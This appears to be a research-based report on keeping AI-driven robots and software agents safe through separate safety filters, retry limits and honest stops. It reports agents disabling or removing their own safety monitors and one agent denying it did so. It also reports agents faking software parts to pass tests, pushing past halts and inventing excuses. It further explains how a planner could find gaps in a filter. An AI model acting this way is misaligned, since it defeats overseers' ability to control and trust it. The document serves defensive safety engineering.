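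OpenAI described two cases in which agents disabled or weakened systems meant to catch their misbehaviour. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol had been told not to send messages on a workplace chat app, and it switched off security alerts during a repair job. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring off.

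OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), both cases happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe.

Reports like these describe cases chosen because they went wrong. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of its monitored outputs. That rate covers all monitored outputs, and most outputs involve no restriction. If an agent met a restriction in one output out of every 1,000, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that it circumvented one restriction in ten. A robot's developer needs the rate among blocked plans, which none of these reports gives.

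### Why agents carry on, and what a separate filter changes

Persistence at the task is the simplest explanation for most of this behaviour. It fits the agents that noticed a halt and finished anyway, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated concern about its maths problems. It also fits the incidents described in a review Anthropic published in September 2026, in which Claude broke into real systems during security exercises. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop.

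Training may produce some of this persistence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation of its models' intrusion into another AI company's systems. During one training run, agents increasingly turned to unintended methods when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. Such rewards create the same incentive that makes a reward maximiser prefer the mirrored wall.

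A robot planner persists as much as a software agent does, because the filter doesn't change the planner's aims. When the filter is separate from the planner, repeating a blocked order only causes a deadlock, while trying different orders may lead the robot to the north corridor or the mirrored wall. Persistence is also useful, since a planner that gave up at the first intervention would deliver very few parcels.

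Ambiguous authority explains other cases better. Both sides of the dispute over the shutdown tests accept that ranking the instructions made a large difference. Munirathinam found the same sensitivity in GPT-4o, which ignored the notice in four of five trials when he told it that the server's owner had authorised the check. He considers this arguably correct. GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code still withdrew. In OpenAI's case with the chat app, the agent may have interpreted an instruction about messages as covering alerts, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

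A delivery robot can face the same conflict if its user says "hurry, I'm sure they won't mind" and the filter reports a person ahead. If the filter is separate from the planner, whether the planner gives authority to the user or the filter doesn't affect whether the motors stop. The exception is a design like *GPTAlly*, in which a language model uses the user's words to change the filter's settings.

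For robots, a clear ranking also has a limit that the shutdown tests could not reveal. If the system prompt says that the filter's decisions take priority over the delivery, a planner that drives along the mirrored wall has still obeyed it, because the filter did not block that route. The instruction has to prioritize avoiding the hazard itself, for example "do not pass close to people, even if the filter allows it".

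The lack of a permitted way to stop best explains the invented excuses, and the compliance officer's results support this explanation. It explains less elsewhere, because having a way to stop may be necessary for caution but isn't sufficient. Most of Munirathinam's agents carried on even though they could stop at any time and the halt included exact instructions for doing so.

Whether this explanation applies depends almost entirely on how engineers build the robot. A planner whose only outputs are turns and forward moves, for example, cannot report that it should go no further, and the filter cannot add that option. In most situations a robot can stand still safely while someone decides what to do, so it is easier to give a robot a way to stop and honestly report the problem than to give one to an agent talking with an angry customer.

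In the robot-dog trials and in OpenAI's two cases, the agent could change the safeguard itself, and several agents did. A separate filter does prevent this, however persistent the planner is, if the planner has no access to the filter's program or settings. Munirathinam measured a similar effect for software agents. A program that ended the run as soon as a halt request appeared stopped all 120 runs, while the request alone stopped 28 of 120.

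The remaining risk is that the filter lets a dangerous plan through, for example because its position estimates lack the justified error limits that *Physical AI* calls for.

The software results do not show how often a robot planner would use a gap in its safety filter to get around a block. The rate could be far lower than the 52% in the simulated robot-dog trials, because a gap has to exist and the planner has to find it. It could also be higher, because developers train models not to disobey, and preventing a shutdown is plainly disobedient, while driving along a mirrored wall looks like an ordinary detour. A planner could choose that detour without the planner or the operator recognizing it as disobedience.

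## Retry limits, safe stops and a filter the planner cannot change

If a planner can treat a way around the safety filter as an ordinary detour, the rest of the robot's software has to keep people safe whatever the planner proposes. It also has to stop the replanning at some point, because a planner that keeps receiving feedback can continue until the battery runs out. A system designed for a Moon base does both, though it has so far been tested only in simulation.

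### A rover that checks before doing anything permanent

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AKR (asymmetric knowledge-level replanning), a method for carrying out a language model's plans without trusting the model. In the main example, a power unit at an uncrewed base has failed and needs a new module, but the spare turns out not to work. There are working modules in a neighbouring unit that is switched on, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The rover therefore needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

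AKR sorts the rover's actions into reversible ones, such as driving or picking something up, and irreversible ones. The two irreversible actions are removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo at its destination, where it locks into place. Every action has preconditions, facts that must be true before it starts, such as "Earth has given permission" or "the stand is empty".

The software keeps a knowledge state that marks each fact as true, false or undecided. It starts with surveyed facts, such as where the units are. After that, only measurements can change an entry, not the inventory or anything the planner writes. If the planner writes "permission granted", that fact stays undecided until the reply from Earth arrives. After each action, sensors check whether the intended effects happened. An inconclusive check sets a fact back to undecided, even if it was marked true.

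The knowledge state determines which proposals run:

- A reversible action runs unless the software has marked one of its preconditions as false.
- An irreversible action runs only if the software has marked all of its preconditions as true.

When the planner proposes an irreversible action too early, the software withholds it and calculates which set of measurements would settle every undecided precondition in time with the least effort. The planner can test a guess directly with a reversible action, because a wrong guess only wastes time. If the rover reaches for a spare that isn't there, the software requires a measurement before allowing another attempt that relies on the same guess.

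AKR includes the knowledge state and the software's feedback in each prompt, so the planner can identify exactly which fact is blocking its plan. The planner still can't change that fact by asserting it.

### Three theorems and a certified hold

Theorem 1 guarantees that no irreversible action runs on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. It assumes that conclusive measurements are correct and that actions change only the facts listed in their descriptions. The proof shows step by step that every fact marked as true in the knowledge state is true, because the state starts out correct and every update comes from a correct measurement.

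Theorem 2 shows that any system that decides from the clock and the knowledge state alone, and verifies every precondition of an irreversible action, must spend a minimum time on checks. AKR spends exactly that minimum unless an ordinary action could have settled the fact in less time. In the runs with a language model, 17 of the 19 sets of checks before irreversible actions took the minimum time, and each of the 17 was a single label reading that took 5.7 seconds.

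Theorem 3 shows that the run ends with probability one, either with the goal verified by measurement or in a certified hold. It assumes that the planner always finds a workable plan when one exists, that the task remains solvable, and that every action and check has some chance of succeeding.

A certified hold is a stop with a proof that the rover cannot safely carry out a particular irreversible action for the rest of the mission. Earth may have refused permission, or it may be too late for a reply to arrive in time. In one run, the planner proposed asking for permission 107 seconds after the deadline, and the software stopped the mission a tenth of a second later. An operator learns much more from a certified hold than from a timeout, because the hold identifies the blocked action. However, the proof covers only that action, so the rover would stop even if there were another way to reach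 the goal.

Nobody can prove that a language model always finds a workable plan, so the rover also has fixed limits of 80 skills and 200 planner calls per run. The run ends if it reaches either limit, and Theorem 1 still holds.

### Tests with bad plans and bad records

Huang and colleagues first tested AKR in a simplified simulation, with a search program as the planner. They corrupted up to 100% of the plans that contained an irreversible action and, in other trials, up to 100% of the inventory. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and ran while a precondition was false. AKR executed no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials with correct observations. The theorem rules out such actions under these conditions, so the result mainly confirms that the code implements the method correctly.

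A rule based on an older planner, FF-Replan, has the rover run any action whose preconditions are not known to be false. Under this rule, the rover executed a hazardous action in 7% of the trials. In nearly all of these trials, it had never checked the false precondition or had checked it inconclusively. The deliberate corruption of plans was not the cause. Even without corruption, only 48 of the 1,938 plans with an irreversible action included a check beforehand.

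A more detailed physics simulation used the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner. In 58 runs with AKR, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times during normal work. In the inserted-proposal runs, the researchers placed four more such actions at the front of the model's plan. AKR withheld all 23. The FF-Replan rule executed all 21 that arose in its 36 runs, and eight of them were hazardous.

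| Inserted proposal | Result with AKR | Result with the FF-Replan rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a module from a live unit, when Earth will refuse permission | 3 runs, no hazardous removals, all ended in a certified hold | 3 runs, 2 hazardous removals |
| Hand over cargo onto an occupied stand | 4 runs, no hazardous handovers, 3 deliveries completed | 6 runs, 4 hazardous handovers, 1 delivery completed |

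These runs tested whether the software withholds a premature action even when it comes first in the plan. They did not test circumvention, because the rules already classed the inserted actions as irreversible. A planner that had found a gap in the rules would propose an action they treat as harmless.

The researchers also tested a stricter rule that verifies the preconditions of every action, including reversible ones. It prevented hazardous actions just as well, but its median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 for AKR. The stricter rule could also leave the rover stuck. Reading a label required an empty gripper, but the rover sometimes could not put down what it was holding without information it could get only from another reading.

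### When the measurements are wrong

In further trials, the researchers made sensor readings wrong at random. AKR executed no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1% to 2%. At 5%, two of 1,000 trials contained a hazardous action, and at 10%, four did. In the physics simulation, 0.72% of readings were wrong, which is within the range where no hazardous actions occurred.

That margin may be smaller on a real robot, because the trials drew each error independently. A damaged label or poor light can produce the same wrong reading every time, so a repeated check would not reveal the error.

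Some actions classified as reversible also turned out to be permanent. The rover dropped items in 10 of 196 pick-and-place operations, and in five AKR runs an item landed where the rover could not retrieve it. Actions are even harder to classify near people, because driving forward is reversible on an empty floor but not if the robot hits someone. A delivery robot could treat "pass a person" as a separate irreversible action that requires a verified clearance, but it would still need a motion filter to check each movement.

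The third value, undecided, could help with the mirrored wall. A filter with only two values treats "no person detected" as "clear". Engineers who know that reflections distort the laser's readings can make the filter mark the space beside the mirror as undecided and stop the robot there. But if nobody knows about the problem, a wrong reading looks conclusive, and the assumption behind Theorem 1 fails.

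### "Revise this step" or "stop and explain"

AKR's feedback covers what is undecided, but a planner also needs feedback on whether to look for another plan at all. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for software agents that provides this. A language model checks each planned action and returns one of three decisions, with an explanation. "Proceed" lets the action run. "Update" directs the agent to remove the unsafe part and keep working on the user's task. "Refuse" directs it to end the task with a written refusal.

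For the corridor robot, an update might be "A person is in the way. Keep the delivery task, but wait or choose another route." A refusal might be "Every route to the room is closed. Stay at reception and report this."

Sun and colleagues tested the filter on ordinary tasks into which an attacker had inserted harmful instructions. Averaged over four agents and two kinds of attack, it made a large difference:

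| Version | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| Three decisions, before training the filter model | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| Three decisions, after training | 10.4% | 68.6% |

The untrained model had the same three options but mostly told agents to refuse. Training taught it to ask for revisions instead, which more than doubled completed tasks but also nearly doubled successful attacks. A robot's filter can avoid this trade-off by keeping the check on motion separate from the message. A mistaken "revise" would then lead only to another blocked plan, provided the filter has no gap.

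### How many tries to allow

Suppose each replan has a probability of 0.3 of producing a safe plan that completes the task, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

> 1 − 0.7ⁿ

This gives 66% for three tries and 88% for six, which makes a high limit look worthwhile.

But failed plans often share a cause. Suppose instead that in half of all blockages no safe plan exists because every route is closed, and in the other half each try succeeds with probability 0.6. The first try still succeeds 30% of the time, but the chance of success within n tries is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ).

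| Tries | Success if tries are independent | Success if half the blockages have no solution | Planning time at 18.8 s per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 19 s |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 38 s |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 56 s |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 75 s |
| 6 | 88% | 50% | 113 s |

Doubling the limit from three to six now adds only three percentage points to the chance of success. After three failures, there is only a 6% chance that a safe plan exists, so a fourth try has less than a 4% chance of success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general result that, for the same average success rate, a cause shared by all the tries can only lower the chance that at least one succeeds.

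Extra tries also give the planner more chances to find a gap in the filter. If no safe plan exists and each try has a 5% chance of finding a gap, the planner has a 14% chance of finding one within three tries and a 26% chance within six.

Results from software agents are much closer to the shared-cause column. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites a coding system that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts would have reached 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts that stay in the prompt and mislead the model, and recommends clearing them before each retry. But another coding system, which started afresh each time, solved only 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, while independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. Yang attributes this second gap to some tasks being harder on every attempt. The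 same cause could account for much of the first gap.

Clearing a robot planner's prompt completely would also delete the filter's report. AKR avoids this by rebuilding each prompt from its log, so each new prompt still includes the measured facts and the software's feedback.

Switching to a different language model may not help much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of coding requests, and every model failed all eight of its attempts on 19 of the chains. When two models both failed a chain, they first failed at the same request in 45% of cases, compared with about 5% expected if their failures were unrelated.

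Sun and colleagues' filter allows three attempts. Of the 1,885 cases in which it requested a revision, 93.4% ended in "proceed" or "refuse" at the next check and another 4.1% at the following one. The remaining 2.5% reached the limit. If the second revision had also resolved 93.4% of the cases it was applied to, only 0.4% would have reached the limit, so the cases that resist one revision are probably harder than average.

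### Calling a human

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent two retries. If the agent still hasn't fixed the problem, the filter permanently blocks the call and alerts a human, passing on the full task history and all the feedback so far. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the filter turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes (19.9%) and caused two of the 429 that had succeeded without it to fail (0.5%). Most of the faults were ordinary mistakes such as skipped steps or wrong details, so the result shows that a short retry loop can repair mistakes but doesn't show that it makes an agent careful around hazards. The figures also don't show how often the agent needed a human.

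Other systems use different limits. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) allows a robot 11 model calls per trial, but ends the trial early if the model repeats the same output after one retry. The software translation system in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) typically calls a human after 5 to 10 rounds without progress. It can allow more rounds because a failed translation only wastes computing time, while a robot's failed plan may bring it close to a person again.

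A very low limit also has drawbacks. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a real robot that practised handling cubes with and without a limit of two failures. Human interventions per success were 0.14 without the limit and 0.29 with it. There were only five sessions, and most of the extra human time went on cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach. But without the limit, the robot never failed more than twice in a row, so some of the three stops that the limit caused were probably unnecessary.

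Two or three replans seem a reasonable starting point for a robot that can wait safely. The monitor should count them per hazard rather than per step, because otherwise the planner can get a new allowance by rewording "go to the end of the corridor" as "approach the far door". If the hazard changes, for example because the person leaves, the count can start again. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter limit in software for a four-legged robot, where every retry, change of view, switch to another controller and replan uses up part of a fixed budget.

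### Making an honest stop an accepted outcome

A retry limit works best if the planner can also stop and report before reaching it. Without that option, an agent may invent excuses, as GPT-4o did in the bank experiment.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested this with coding agents that had to set up software that could not be set up honestly. Some agents faked the missing parts to pass the tests. An explicit rule against faking parts stopped the model Luna from cheating, but a Qwen model still cheated in 2 of 16 runs under the same rule. The rule worked less well without an instruction and a tool for handing the problem to a human.

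A planner that is offered a way to stop may not take it. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a tool for calling a human made coding agents much less persistent once they had enough evidence that they couldn't fix a fault. But one Qwen model used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs where the obstacle was permanent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents explicit permission to stop, and 12 of them still stopped correctly in fewer than half of the cases that called for it. When the researchers gave two agents a rule about when to stop, one of them became 42 percentage points less accurate on tasks where it should have continued. Developers therefore have to test a robot both on tasks where it should stop and on tasks where it should continue.

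Software outside the planner should therefore enforce the limit. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents that search for information, and every model performed better when software enforced the stopping rule than when the rule was only in its prompt.

### Keeping rules, sensors and evidence away from the planner

The same separation matters even more for the filter. If the planner can edit the rules, it can get a blocked plan permitted without making it any safer. If it can choose which sensor the filter uses, it can choose one that fails to detect the person. If the filter accepts the planner's own statements as evidence, a single false statement that the corridor is clear has the same effect. A planner can do any of this by mistake, without bad intent.

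Theorem 1 depends on this separation. If a planner could change even one precondition of an irreversible action, the guarantee would depend on the planner being right.

Wang and colleagues apply the same principle to their four-legged robot. The program that verifies each step does not receive the planner's conclusions, so a planner statement such as "the cup has been grasped" can express intent but cannot count as proof that the step succeeded. No later component can overrule a safety veto. The system also revises its settings between missions, but it cannot weaken the check that decides whether a step is complete. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the robot on a real warehouse inspection but did not compare it with a version that lacked these restrictions.

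The planner can still influence the evidence indirectly, because it chooses where the robot goes and therefore what the sensors can detect, and driving along the mirrored wall exploits this. Engineers can reduce the problem by using a sensor that the robot's route doesn't affect, such as a ceiling camera.

### Does detailed feedback reveal the edge of the constraint?

One objection to detailed feedback is that "blocked at 0.50 metres" also tells the planner that 0.51 will pass.

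*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found good evidence for this objection with software agents. In its tests, an attacker read every message from the filter and adapted. With a fixed refusal message, 30.3% of attacks succeeded. When the filter explained its refusals, following written guidelines on what not to reveal, 39.3% succeeded, and agents completed only 1.5 percentage points more of their users' tasks.

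The effect of an explanation depended on its content. In one example, an attacker tries to redirect a rent payment to a new account. If the filter reports that a recipient must appear in two transaction records, the attacker can forge a record. If it reports that the user asked to change only the amount, the agent can correct the payment and the attacker learns nothing useful.

Man and colleagues then trained a filter's decisions and messages against such attackers. In the clearest comparison, the filter made decisions the same way but sent either a fixed message or the messages it had learned. The learned messages raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 60.1% to 86.1%, and about 22% of attacks succeeded either way.

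A robot planner is usually not an attacker, but one that is determined to finish a delivery could use the same information to get around the filter if the filter has gaps. If it has none, knowing the exact limit only helps the planner stay within it. *MetaPermit* (2026) compared full explanations, a generic denial and silence under a fixed policy that the agent could not change. Full explanations helped agents recover without making attacks more successful, although the test had only 70 cases.

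If a filter has a gap, hiding its limit would not protect it for long, because the planner can find the limit by trial and error. In the corridor example, the filter caps the speed in metres per second at the remaining margin in metres, so anyone who knows the rule can work out from a logged speed of 0.11 metres per second that the robot has 11 centimetres left.

The message should therefore start with the hazard and the acceptable outcomes: "A person is standing in the corridor. Wait, take another route, or stop and report." The exact trace can go to the engineers. If the planner needs a distance, the monitor can give it a wider one than the filter enforces, such as one metre instead of half a metre. A planner that goes right up to the stated limit then still has half a metre to spare. This keeps the planner from treating the filter's actual limit as its target, though it doesn't close the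 gap at the mirror.

### Auditing the routes that pass

When a planner circumvents the filter, the log shows no intervention, so auditors also have to check the trips that passed for hazards. Trips that followed a block are the most useful to check, because a block is what would prompt the planner to try a way around the filter.

An auditor could check these trips against recordings from a camera that the filter does not use. If 1% of the new routes after a block are circumventions, checking 300 such routes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one circumvention.

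### What the filter still cannot prevent

Keeping the filter independent protects its rules from the planner but does not make the rules complete. RoboGuard uses a separate language model to write safety rules for the current scene. *Physical AI* notes that this model is isolated from the user's prompts, so a manipulative instruction cannot reach it directly. But when *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested RoboGuard, every harmful plan that passed its check did so because the model had written a rule incorrectly.

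The filter's rules may also omit a hazard. The filter in the corridor only limits how close the robot gets to people, so it does nothing about a leaking parcel that makes the floor slippery. Feedback cannot help either, because the filter never intervenes and there is nothing to report. The planner might notice the leak in a camera image and stop on its own, which is one reason to want a cautious planner even when the filter works perfectly.

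Stopping can itself be such a hazard. A robot that halts for a person, reaches its retry limit and waits for an operator has done everything its software requires, but it may be blocking a fire exit.
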